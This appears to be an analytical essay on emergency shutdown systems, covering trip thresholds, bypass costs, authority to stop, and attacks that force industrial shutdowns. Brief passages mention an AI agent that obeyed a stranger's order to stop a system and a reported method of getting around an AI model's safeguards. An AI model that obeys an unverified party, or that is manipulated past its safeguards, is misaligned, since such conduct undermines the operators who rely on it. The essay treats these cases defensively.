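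Under the formula, weaker evidence is also enough to justify a smaller shutdown, which usually costs less, provided it would deal with the hazard. The facility that Ansari and colleagues describe has four levels of shutdown, from stopping a single piece of equipment to stopping the whole plant and releasing its pressure.

The calculation assumes the operator has no time to look further. If checking a second gauge takes a minute and the danger is ten minutes away, checking first is better than either shutting down immediately or ignoring the sign. The calculation also assumes the operator can estimate p, which is difficult for rare events.

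### Why most trips can be false

The chance that a given alarm is real depends on how common real emergencies are, as well as on how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, and people often overlook it when they judge an alarm.

A trigger that checks the plant once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks would cause about 0.53 unnecessary shutdowns a year, or roughly one every two years, because a year has 525,600 minutes. If a real emergency occurs once in ten years and the trigger always catches it, the plant would have about 0.63 shutdowns a year, of which 0.1 are real. Only about one shutdown in six would respond to a real emergency, despite the low false alarm rate per check.

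The power grid shows the same effect. Its protection has a much better record, with about 94 of every 100 operations correct, partly because real faults are common. When faults become rarer, the share of misoperations rises even if the equipment works just as well. ReliabilityFirst finds higher misoperation rates in the first and last quarters of the year and links them to fewer operations, since lightning and vegetation cause fewer faults in those months. WECC attributes the West's record-low misoperation rate to an unusually high number of operations that quarter. A serious chemical accident is much rarer than a lightning strike on a power line, so a plant's trigger has to be far more reliable than a grid relay to achieve the same share of real trips.

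A trigger that is wrong five times in six may still be worth having. In the example, the threshold for tripping is 1 per cent, and each trip has about a 16 per cent chance of being real. The false trips cost about $260,000 a year, and the real ones avert an average of $5 million in losses a year. The trigger would break even at ten false trips a year, or about 19 false alarms per million checks. This assumes that nothing else protects the plant against the hazard.

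### When staff stop trusting the protection

Someone who works at the plant for five years would see two or three false trips and have only about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a real one. They might naturally conclude from that experience that the trigger doesn't work, and may then bypass it, as Ye warns.

If we assume, as before, one demand every ten years and $50 million of harm each time, a day with the protection bypassed has an expected cost of about $13,700. A week costs about $96,000, and a bypass forgotten for a year costs $5 million. If a false trip costs $0.5 million, five or six weeks of bypass does about as much expected harm as one false trip. This cost is easy to overlook because it consists entirely of a small chance of disaster.

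Short bypasses can be reasonable. Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas*, a report from a safety-system vendor's 2018 user conference, describes a Malaysian refinery where some safety functions trip if either of two transmitters signals a trip. When a transmitter malfunctions, the refinery may apply an automatic override for a limited time so that staff can respond without a trip. Sharul Rashid, an engineer at Petronas, said an industry standard allows up to an hour. He gave a figure of $10,000 for each of 100 such loops.

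On the illustrative numbers, an hour without protection has an expected cost of about $570, so an override that prevents a costly false trip is worthwhile. The override must have a time limit so that protection returns even if nobody remembers to restore it. The malfunction must also be unrelated to any real danger. A fire that damages a transmitter could trigger the override just when the plant needs to trip, and so could an attacker who tampers with the transmitter first.

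The averages also understate the danger of bypassing because they are based on the assumption that emergencies are equally likely whether the protection is on or off. But staff are most tempted to bypass a function when it keeps tripping, and a real, intermittent fault can look exactly like a bad sensor. The protection would then be off when the danger is greatest.

### What an extra trigger is worth

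The owner of the example plant might add another way to trip it, such as a second stop button, a new sensor or an AI agent with access to the shutdown. How much this is worth depends on what already protects the plant.

Suppose the SIS covers the hazard with a PFD of 0.01, so it misses one demand in 100. With 0.1 demands a year, it misses one every 1,000 years. A perfect extra trigger would catch every demand that the SIS missed, so it would avert

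0.1 × 0.01 × $50 million = $50,000 a year.

One forced trip costs $0.5 million. The new trigger loses as much as it gains if it lets attackers force just one trip in ten years, or if its false trips lead staff to bypass the SIS for an extra four days a year.

If the SIS doesn't cover the hazard, the same trigger averts

0.1 × $50 million = $5 million a year,

and it would take ten forced trips a year to cancel the benefit. An example might be a leak in a part of the plant that has no gas detectors, which a worker can smell.

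The SIS also raises how sure someone should be that an emergency is real before tripping the plant, from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent. With the SIS in place, only one in 100 ignored emergencies leads to an accident, so a trip by hand in a real emergency averts an expected loss of $0.5 million instead of $50 million. A false trip costs the same $0.5 million. About 16 per cent of alarms from the once-a-minute trigger in the earlier example are real, so it would be well worth installing on an unprotected plant but would lose money on a protected one. To break even on the protected plant, it would need to cut its false alarms to about one in five million checks.

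The results depend heavily on the inputs. The next table changes one input at a time and shows what a perfect trigger is worth and how many forced trips would cancel its benefit.

| Change to the example | Value of the extra trigger per year | Forced trips that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| None (SIS with a PFD of 0.01) | $50,000 | 1 in 10 years |
| SIS has a PFD of 0.1 | $500,000 | 1 a year |
| SIS has a PFD of 0.001 | $5,000 | 1 in 100 years |
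| One real demand a year | $500,000 | 1 a year |
| Accident costs $500 million | $500,000 | 1 a year |
| Needless trip costs $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 a year |
| Needless trip costs $5 million | $50,000 | 1 in 100 years |
| No SIS for this hazard | $5 million | 10 a year |

A tenfold error in any one input changes the result tenfold, and owners rarely know the demand rate or the cost of an accident to within a factor of ten. Even with such an error, an extra trigger is worth more for uncovered hazards than for covered ones, because with a PFD of 0.01 the gap between them is a factor of 100.

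Real triggers are imperfect, and one that catches half of the demands the SIS misses is worth half as much as a perfect one. If jammed valves caused half of the SIS's failures and the trigger relied on the same valves, the value in the first row would fall to $25,000 even if the trigger never missed a sign of danger.

The number of forced trips is even harder to estimate than the other inputs. Random faults occur at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker who finds a way to stop the plant can use it again until someone blocks it. Faulty sensors would very rarely cause ten trips in a year, but an attacker could cause that many in a fortnight if the plant restarted quickly each time. The owner should therefore ask how many times an attacker could use the trigger before staff noticed and blocked it, and whether they could do so without losing protection against the hazard.

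### Counting deaths and lost output together

All these calculations weigh accidents against lost production, and many people object to that when the accidents are fatal. The company bears the cost of a needless trip, but workers and neighbours may die in an accident. They have not agreed to trade their safety for the company's output, and higher profits cannot compensate them if they die.

One response is to give safety extra weight. Ansari and colleagues cite HSE guidance under which a company may have to pay for a safety measure that costs up to ten times its estimated benefit where lives are at stake. They use a factor of two for purely financial losses. HSE's factor concerns whether to install a measure, but it can also be used to test the example. Multiplying the $50 million by ten lowers the threshold for tripping an unprotected plant from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It also raises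 the value of an extra trigger on the protected plant to $500,000 a year, but one forced trip a year would cancel that benefit, so even giving safety much more weight does not justify unlimited triggers.

A stronger version of the objection is that no rate of exchange is acceptable. Engineers partly follow this view. They first set a maximum PFD for each safety function and only then look for ways to reduce spurious trips. Cenosco tells designers to confirm that a design still meets its PFD target before adopting it to save money. At the Petronas refinery, a change in the oil price can change whether a third transmitter is worth buying to prevent false trips, as Control Global reports, but the design must meet its safety criteria either way. This keeps the oil price from lowering the standard of protection, but the trade-off remains, because somebody still had to decide how low the PFD should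 be, and a lower one always costs more.

Needless trips can kill too, so even someone who refuses to put a price on life has to compare the lives at risk from tripping and from not tripping. If a needless trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident as deadly as the one a real trip would prevent, C is one thousandth of H and the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. Needlessly stopping a hospital ventilator that has no backup may be as deadly as the fault the stop was meant to prevent. If so, C equals H, and nobody should switch the ventilator off unless the danger is more likely than not to be real.

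## Who holds the authority to stop

The person who weighs a needless shutdown against a possible accident is rarely the only one with a say. The authority to stop a system consists of four rights, which different people can hold. The right to recommend lets a person ask for a stop that somebody else has to order. The right to trigger lets a person stop the system directly. The right to veto lets a person block or cancel a stop, and the right to reset lets a person restart the system.

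In the example plant, a contractor who smells gas can recommend a shutdown by phoning the control room. Either the operator or the SIS can trigger one. If the operator can bypass the SIS, they can veto its shutdowns in advance. A person must request a reset, and the safety logic accepts the request only once the pressure has fallen far enough.

A mistaken recommendation wastes a few minutes of the operator's time. A mistaken trigger causes a trip, which costs about $0.5 million on the example plant's figures, and a mistaken veto or reset can lead to the $50 million accident. It can therefore make sense to let many people recommend or trigger a stop while giving only a few the right to veto or reset.

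Perez treats authority as one part of a theory of stopping with four dimensions: what people can technically interrupt ("technical affordances"), who may interrupt it ("interruption authority"), what evidence justifies doing so ("epistemic triggers") and whose knowledge counts ("epistemic standing"). The four rights subdivide interruption authority. The other dimensions help explain why a right can work well in one place and badly in another. For example, anyone can see that an escalator has caught someone's clothing, but a pressure reading in a refinery means little to a visitor.

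### Escalators: anyone may press

Anyone near an escalator may stop it. Under the machinery standard ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop, and the stop must override all other functions, so nobody can veto it. A bystander can also call for help and recommend a stop, but doesn't need to. Staff normally restart the escalator.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For over twenty minutes other riders went by, and none used the clearly marked stop button, according to Perez. Braddish, in *Escalator accident*, reports that more than a dozen commuters walked past. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

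Giving more people the right to press the button may do less than expected to ensure that someone does, because people don't decide independently. Each person who walks past makes the scene look less like an emergency to the next, and anyone may assume that somebody else has already called for help. If 12 passers-by did decide independently, and each had a one in five chance of pressing the button, the chance that none of them would press it would be only about 7 per cent. The video doesn't show whether the riders overlooked the button, misjudged the danger or thought they weren't allowed to press it.

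On 31 July 2026 the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. By then the transit authority had run a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and this time a fellow rider pressed one (Elevator World, 2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but the local news station WHDH (2026) reported that the rider who helped was just ahead of her, and so was well placed to notice.

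Staff who see stopping an escalator as their job may act faster than a crowd. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a rider with a pushcart who fell backwards on an escalator. The station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds later and went to help. But a manager can't watch every escalator all the time, so the public's right to press the stop button is still useful, even if people often fail to use it.

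Washington's transit authority used to avoid publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Riders had the right to trigger a stop, but many can't have known it. The authority ordered prominent signs in 1989, after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing.

The fear of pranks was reasonable, since an emergency stop is abrupt. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps gently over up to 60 inches. Using it for emergencies too would make pranks less dangerous, but the steps could drag trapped clothing up to five feet further.

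### Process plants: recommending and ordering

In a chemical plant, a shutdown done in the wrong order can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. U.S. federal rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals therefore assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". The Supreme Court recognised a much weaker right for other employees in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). They may refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but their refusal does not shut down the plant.

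California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Since October 2017, the state's petroleum refineries have had to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order a shutdown and can reject an employee's recommendation. The refinery's operating staff still decide on restarts.

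Qualified operators can still misread the evidence. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014, high-pressure alarms began to sound at 2:51 in the morning. The staff had the authority to stop the process but didn't realize they should, because they blamed the alarms on water collecting in the vent pipes, a common and long-standing problem there. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

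An operator who screens workers' warnings will dismiss some real ones along with the false alarms. If workers in the example plant could trip it over a leak that only they can smell, and always did so in time, they would avert $5 million of harm a year. If they can only recommend a trip, and the operator wrongly dismisses one warning in ten, the rate that HSE assumes for operator errors in general, the plant loses $500,000 of that benefit a year. One needless trip costs the same amount, so the operator's review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one a year.

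If an SIS with a PFD of 0.01 already covers the hazard, the operator's mistakes in reviewing warnings cost much less, only $5,000 a year. The review would pay for itself by preventing one needless trip in a hundred years. So a right to recommend a trip is usually enough where the SIS can detect the danger, but there is a good case for letting workers trip the plant themselves when only people nearby can detect it. That case is stronger if the operator is hard to reach, because the calculation assumes that every warning arrives in time.

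Government inspectors often have less authority to stop operations than people expect. A U.S. workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and can only tell the employer and workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a federal court order. The U.S. environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court isn't feasible. In the European Union, the authorities must prohibit a major-hazard site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

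### Trains: when an alarm is only a message

A passenger alarm on a modern British train applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The passenger can therefore trigger the brakes at a platform but can only recommend a stop once the train is under way. In both cases the crew decides when the train may continue.

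One could also describe the passenger as triggering a stop that the driver may veto. If the driver does nothing, the train stops under this arrangement but carries on if the passenger can only recommend a stop. Which is better depends, like the choice of a fail-safe state, on whether it is safe to stop where the train is, and in a smoke-filled tunnel it may not be.

Railways have also used the opposite default, in which many people could trigger a stop and the driver could not veto it. Perez found that under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, guards, drivers, gatekeepers and other staff carried small explosive charges, which they could place on the rails to warn an approaching train of an obstruction. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal.

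The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each. Without the number of genuine alarms, we can't tell what share were malicious. But a false alarm can still delay trains when the driver has the final say on whether to stop, because somebody has to find out what happened.

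Safety can also suffer when passengers can no longer trigger a stop and can only recommend one. In August 2013 an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage of a London Underground train with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers used the alarm but couldn't open the doors. About 13 people, some of them children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response" and could see no staff.

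Much the same happened at Clapham Common station in May 2023, when a train stopped with two of its six cars still in the tunnel. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out on their own. The investigators thought the failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have been an underlying factor.

The alarms at both stations worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that their message had arrived. People who believe their recommendation went unheard will look for something they can do themselves, and on an Underground train the alternatives are worse than an unnecessary stop. Anyone who replaces a trigger with a recommendation should therefore reply promptly, even if only to tell passengers that the driver knows and will open the doors at the next platform.

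### The withdrawal of two AI models

A government that wants to stop part of an AI service may find that the company can only switch off the whole service, whereas an escalator's stop button stops only that escalator.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Three days later the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, according to Perez, so it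 withdrew the models from everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a commercial model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that case, but the government did not publish the specific finding behind its order.

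The government had the right to trigger the stop, and Anthropic carried it out. The company could argue against the order but had no veto. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method. The government checked the fix, so in practice it also had a say in the reset, though no statute set conditions for it.

A stop that cuts off more users than necessary costs more than a precise one, so it needs stronger evidence. Suppose that cutting off only the targeted users would cost $1 million and the feared misuse would do $100 million of harm. The stop is worth ordering if the misuse is at least about 1 per cent likely. If the targeted users are a tenth of the total and the company has to cut off everybody, the cost rises to about $10 million and the threshold to about 10 per cent.

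Those figures are only illustrative. Foreign nationals may well have made up more than half of Fable's users, in which case withdrawing it from everyone cut off fewer than twice as many people as a stop limited to foreign nationals. The order was meant to improve security, but it also took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to defend networks, a loss that user counts don't capture.

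A company that wants to be able to shut off access for only some users has to build the means before anyone needs it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, tells companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of their users. With such controls, some users would lie, and every user would have to supply personal information all the time for a shutdown that may never happen.

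Aviation shows how authorities can plan the reset as well as the stop. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe followed the next day, and the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the day after. Each authority could ground the flights under its control without waiting for the others, and none waited until the cause had been found. The airlines knew who would decide when the aircraft could fly again and what they had to prove. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before returning to service.

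Courts can sometimes block a government's order to stop. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the U.S. government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The ruling covered only that order, so the government could still issue another. It withdrew the first order and issued a new one to the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt.

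### What AI laws require

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. A requirement counted if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it.

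The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty entries are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem. Counting them as one entry would give seven in 28. The list also includes technical standards and company policies, most of which are voluntary and could hardly contain a binding duty.

The more striking gap is that no instrument in the survey specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Some instruments do provide for the other rights. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident with measures that can include suspending the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must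 comply unless there is "good cause" not to, which could allow it to veto the shutdown.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article does not specify who may order them to press the button, what evidence they need, or who is liable if they press it too late or without good reason. It gives no public authority the power to use the button, although authorities have separate powers to restrict or recall a dangerous system. Article 26(5) requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But the organisation monitors the system against the provider's instructions and may have no independent way of finding the risk.

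The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the original dates may not hold. Article 14 covers only people stopping an AI system and doesn't settle whether an AI agent should have the right to stop a plant.

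In some cases, stopping an AI system would take better technology, not only better laws. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents, and resolved their disagreements under rules fixed in advance. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents. In 632 incidents, a stop would have been possible if a missing element had been in place. That element was legal authority in 506 of them and technology in 126.

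By contrast, technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act on their own over several steps, though only six of the 30 involved software agents and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The classifications are open to dispute because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents. The rules also counted harms from deepfakes and similar content spread on platforms as legal gaps, which raised the legal share. Even so, giving someone the authority to stop an autonomous machine achieves little if there is no working way to stop it.

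### Are penalties enough to prevent misuse?

One way to deal with pranks and malicious alarms is to let anyone press the button and punish those who misuse it. Under London's railway byelaws, anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause" commits an offence and may be fined. The advantage is that nobody needs permission in an emergency, and the wording protects a person who makes an honest mistake.

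Greater Anglia's 219 malicious activations happened even though such misuse is an offence. Penalties might have prevented many more, but they can deter only people who think they might be identified. Perez points out that when anyone may press a button, it is also hard to trace who did. Cameras and witnesses help in a station, though less in a crowd.

The penalty also has to make up for the offenders who aren't caught. If the police catch one in ten, the fine has to be ten times the harm for offenders to pay, on average, for what they cause. A 19-minute delay to one train might call for a fine that an ordinary person could pay. For a forced trip that costs $0.5 million, the fine would have to be $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the authorities can bring them to court.

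Many people who attack industrial plants are beyond the reach of prosecutors. The U.S. announced charges over the Triton attack about four and a half years after the refinery's second shutdown, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. An attacker can also act through an AI agent, so that the records show the agent's identity instead of the attacker's, and a fine can't deter the agent.

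Penalties are therefore a reasonable safeguard for an escalator, where the offender has to be present, can stop only one machine and does limited harm in most cases. Much of the protection comes from requiring physical presence. A stop command sent over a network removes that protection, since one person can stop many machines from another country. The owner of such a system needs to check who is sending the command, limit how much each sender can stop, and perhaps let remote users only recommend a stop.

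Even those checks apply only to people who use the official controls. Someone who forges a stop signal to a train, or cuts the cable to a plant's shutdown valve, can force a stop without holding any of the four rights.

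## How attackers force a shutdown

To force a trip, an attacker must make a shutdown system, or the people in charge of it, respond as they would to a real emergency. Attackers can do this in four ways, which differ in what they forge or damage.

| What the attacker forges or damages | How it might look in the example plant | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement | A transmitter reports high pressure when the pressure is normal | Hatch nuclear plant, 2008 |
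| The stop message | A false command, or a cut cable, closes the shutdown valve | Polish trains, 2023 |
| The identity of the person ordering the stop | A caller pretends to be the shift manager | An AI agent that obeyed a stranger, 2026 |
| Confidence that it is safe to go on | Intruders leave signs that they may have reached the SIS | Triton, 2017, and Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |

A cut cable counts as a forged stop message because a de-energise-to-trip valve responds the same way to both. Attackers can also force a shutdown without a false reading or order, by undermining confidence in the protection until the operators, or a controller that checks its own condition, can no longer confirm that it is sound.

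Of the four industrial cases, only the Polish one was certainly a forced trip. The Hatch shutdown was an accident, the Triton intruders were trying to prevent trips, and the criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline may have wanted only a ransom. The other three still show how an attacker could force a shutdown.

### False stop signals on Polish trains

Polish trains carry radios with an emergency function called radio-stop. When a driver or signaller sends a radio-stop signal, trains within range brake to a halt. The older, analogue version does not check who sent the signal, so anyone who can imitate it can stop every train nearby.

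Late on Friday 25 August 2023, somebody used false signals to stop trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland* reported that more than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30 and that traffic resumed at about 02:00. On Sunday morning, five trains stopped on the line between Warsaw and Białystok and set off again after a few minutes, according to Radio Kielce's *Policja zatrzymała dwóch mężczyzn*. More trains stopped around noon. By early Tuesday afternoon, false signals had stopped another 25 passenger trains in four regions (TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*).

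Police in Białystok arrested two men, aged 24 and 29. The older man was a serving police officer, and the force dismissed him within days, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). A court ordered both men held for three months.

The signals had been occurring for years before they made international news that weekend. In *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) counted 488 unauthorised radio-stop signals in 2020, 440 in 2021, 482 in 2022 and 561 in the first nine months of 2023. Together they delayed trains by 4,334 minutes, a little over two minutes per signal. The count includes signals from unknown senders, so some may have been mistakes by train crews. PKP PLK, the company that runs most of Poland's tracks, responded partly by asking train operators for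 explanations.

The delay figures are hard to reconcile with the reports from Szczecin. If 20 trains had each stood still for two and a half hours, the delays that night would have totalled 3,000 minutes, twice what NIK recorded for the first nine months of 2023. Either most of the trains moved off much sooner or the official figures leave out some of the delay.

PKP PLK said the August signals had put no passengers in danger. The country's internal security agency took a later case more seriously, saying that a 57-year-old man had spent more than a year stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław and had risked causing a large-scale disaster (ABW, 2025). Officers caught him in the act on 3 April 2025. Both sources may have had reasons to slant their accounts, the railway to play down the danger and the agency to stress it when announcing an arrest. A train stopped on a bridge is probably safe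 if the signals hold back the trains behind it, but passengers would find it hard to get out if something else went wrong.

The lasting remedy is a digital radio system called GSM-R. After the August signals, PKP PLK's president promised to speed up the switch from analogue to digital radios and put the total cost at about 200 million złoty (Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*). That is about 46,000 złoty per minute of delay that the auditors attributed to false signals over nearly four years. Those delays alone could not justify the expense, but the railway also wanted digital radio for other reasons, and a hostile state might use the same weakness at a much worse moment.

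Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025) told parliament in a letter that the railway can switch off analogue radio-stop completely only once GSM-R is running. The GSM-R project covers about 13,800 kilometres of line, and the ministry could give no completion date because the railway was in mediation with its contractor. Meanwhile, PKP PLK had begun replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that can use a harder-to-imitate signal.

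The first GSM-R lines went into full service in December 2025. A second group followed in March 2026, bringing the total to about 1,500 kilometres, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of the planned length. In October 2026 the company finished testing GSM-R on the main line south from Warsaw, according to netTG.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* (2026), but the train control system that depends on it had not yet been tested.

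Digital radio can also stop trains by accident. On the evening of 23 June 2026, Germany's digital train radio failed, and the railway held trains at stations across the country for about two hours (Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026)). The newer system makes false signals much harder to send, but a whole country's trains may depend on one network.

### Missing data at the Hatch nuclear plant

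On 7 March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a computer at the Edwin I. Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer was on the plant's business network and monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The update synchronised data between the business network and the control system's network, so when the engineer restarted the computer, it also reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the reactor's cooling water and shut down one of the plant's two reactors for 48 hours (Brian Krebs, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Washington Post, 2008).

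A reactor of that size would have produced about 42,000 megawatt-hours in two days, worth roughly $1.7 million at the $40 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier for nuclear outages. The operator said its technicians knew that data could flow both ways between the networks, but the engineer did not know that restarting one computer would reset the other. Technicians then physically disconnected the affected machines.

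An intruder on the business network could have caused the same shutdown without faking a convincing water level, because missing data was enough to trigger it. Treating missing data as a sign of danger is usually right, just as a safety valve should close when its cable breaks. The weak point was that an office computer could change data on the control system. Office staff who need to read the plant's data can use a link that only carries data out of the control system, which doesn't give an intruder a way in.

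Poland's railways had a much larger accident of this kind on 17 March 2022, when a supplier's software update made the computers in local control centres encode dates wrongly and signallers lost control of traffic on 1,123 kilometres of line. NIK counted 457 cancelled trains and 128,579 minutes of delay, about 30 times the delay from all the unauthorised radio-stop signals between January 2020 and September 2023. The disruption also spread to lines whose equipment was working normally. PKP PLK claimed contractual penalties of 272,000 złoty, about two złoty per minute of delay.

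Nobody attacked the railway that day, but a capable attacker would probably target the control centres' updates. A faulty update can reach every centre that installs it, while a false radio signal reaches only the trains within range. A supplier can limit the damage by updating a few centres first and checking that they keep working before updating the rest.

### How a shutdown exposed Triton

In 2017, intruders tried to disable a refinery's safety system by using the Triton malware to reprogram its controllers. The malware shut the plant down twice, which exposed the intrusion.

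Some well-known details of the case rest on weaker evidence than others. Perez points out that press reports are the source for identifying the plant as Saudi and for dating the first shutdown to June 2017. In 2020, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned a Russian research institute over the malware, but that was a government decision, not a court's finding. The U.S. announcement of charges gives neither the length of the two shutdowns nor their cost.

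According to later press accounts, the plant treated the first shutdown as an equipment fault and restarted. The mistake was understandable, since equipment faults cause most spurious trips, but it left the intruders in the network for about two more months. A plant that cannot explain why its safety system tripped should therefore check for tampering before it restarts, even if a broken part seems much more likely.

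The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. If they had turned the key the other way, a remote intruder would have needed someone at the cabinet.

Forcing a trip would have been easier than disabling the controllers unnoticed, but each trip gives the owner a reason to examine the controllers, so an attacker may be able to force only one or two. This makes it a poor method for someone who has spent months breaking in and hopes to keep their access.

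### Why Colonial Pipeline stopped itself

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's business computers. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted files and was demanding payment to unlock them.

The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the next hour to a Senate committee that June. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who issued a stop-work order for the whole pipeline. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles by 6:10. A supervisor on duty had the authority to halt nearly half of a region's fuel supply. The company wanted to keep the malware from reaching the computers that ran the pipeline, if it had not already. Investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had reached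 those computers.

The supervisor's decision may still have been right. At six in the morning nobody knew how far the attackers had got, and someone with control of a fuel pipeline might cause a spill or an explosion. But the more harm a needless shutdown does, the more likely an accident must be to justify it, and this shutdown turned out to be very disruptive. Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes, but the company did not begin restarting it until the afternoon of 12 May, more than five days later. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

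Much of the harm from the shutdown came from the slow restart. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had not prepared adequately to shut down and restart the pipeline by hand, and that this had contributed to the fuel shortages. A company that can run its pipeline safely without its business computers can reasonably stop on weak evidence because it can restart soon. It may also have less need to stop.

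Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoin. The attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password. Within weeks the government ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents and to appoint a contact reachable at any hour.

DarkSide may not have planned for the pipeline to stop. But other attackers could learn from the case that they can halt a well-protected system by breaking into a less protected one beside it, if the owner cannot quickly show that the two are separate.

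### Why an attacker might want a shutdown

The simplest motive for forcing a shutdown is to hurt a country or a competitor through lost output. Polish media reported that the false signals near Szczecin came with a recording of the Russian national anthem. The recording suggests a political aim, but the signals could also have been a prank, and the anthem doesn't prove who was responsible.

Zubrzycka-Wasil, in *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, describes a case in which a manufacturer is suspected of disabling trains for commercial gain. After another company won a contract to maintain 30 trains, the trains would not run, although nothing was mechanically wrong. The company hired hackers, who concluded that the manufacturer, which had bid for the same contract and lost, might have programmed false failures into the trains. Some of these would appear after a train had spent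 more than ten days at a competing workshop. The manufacturer has denied sabotage. If the hackers were right, the purpose was to make competitors look incompetent and win back the maintenance work.

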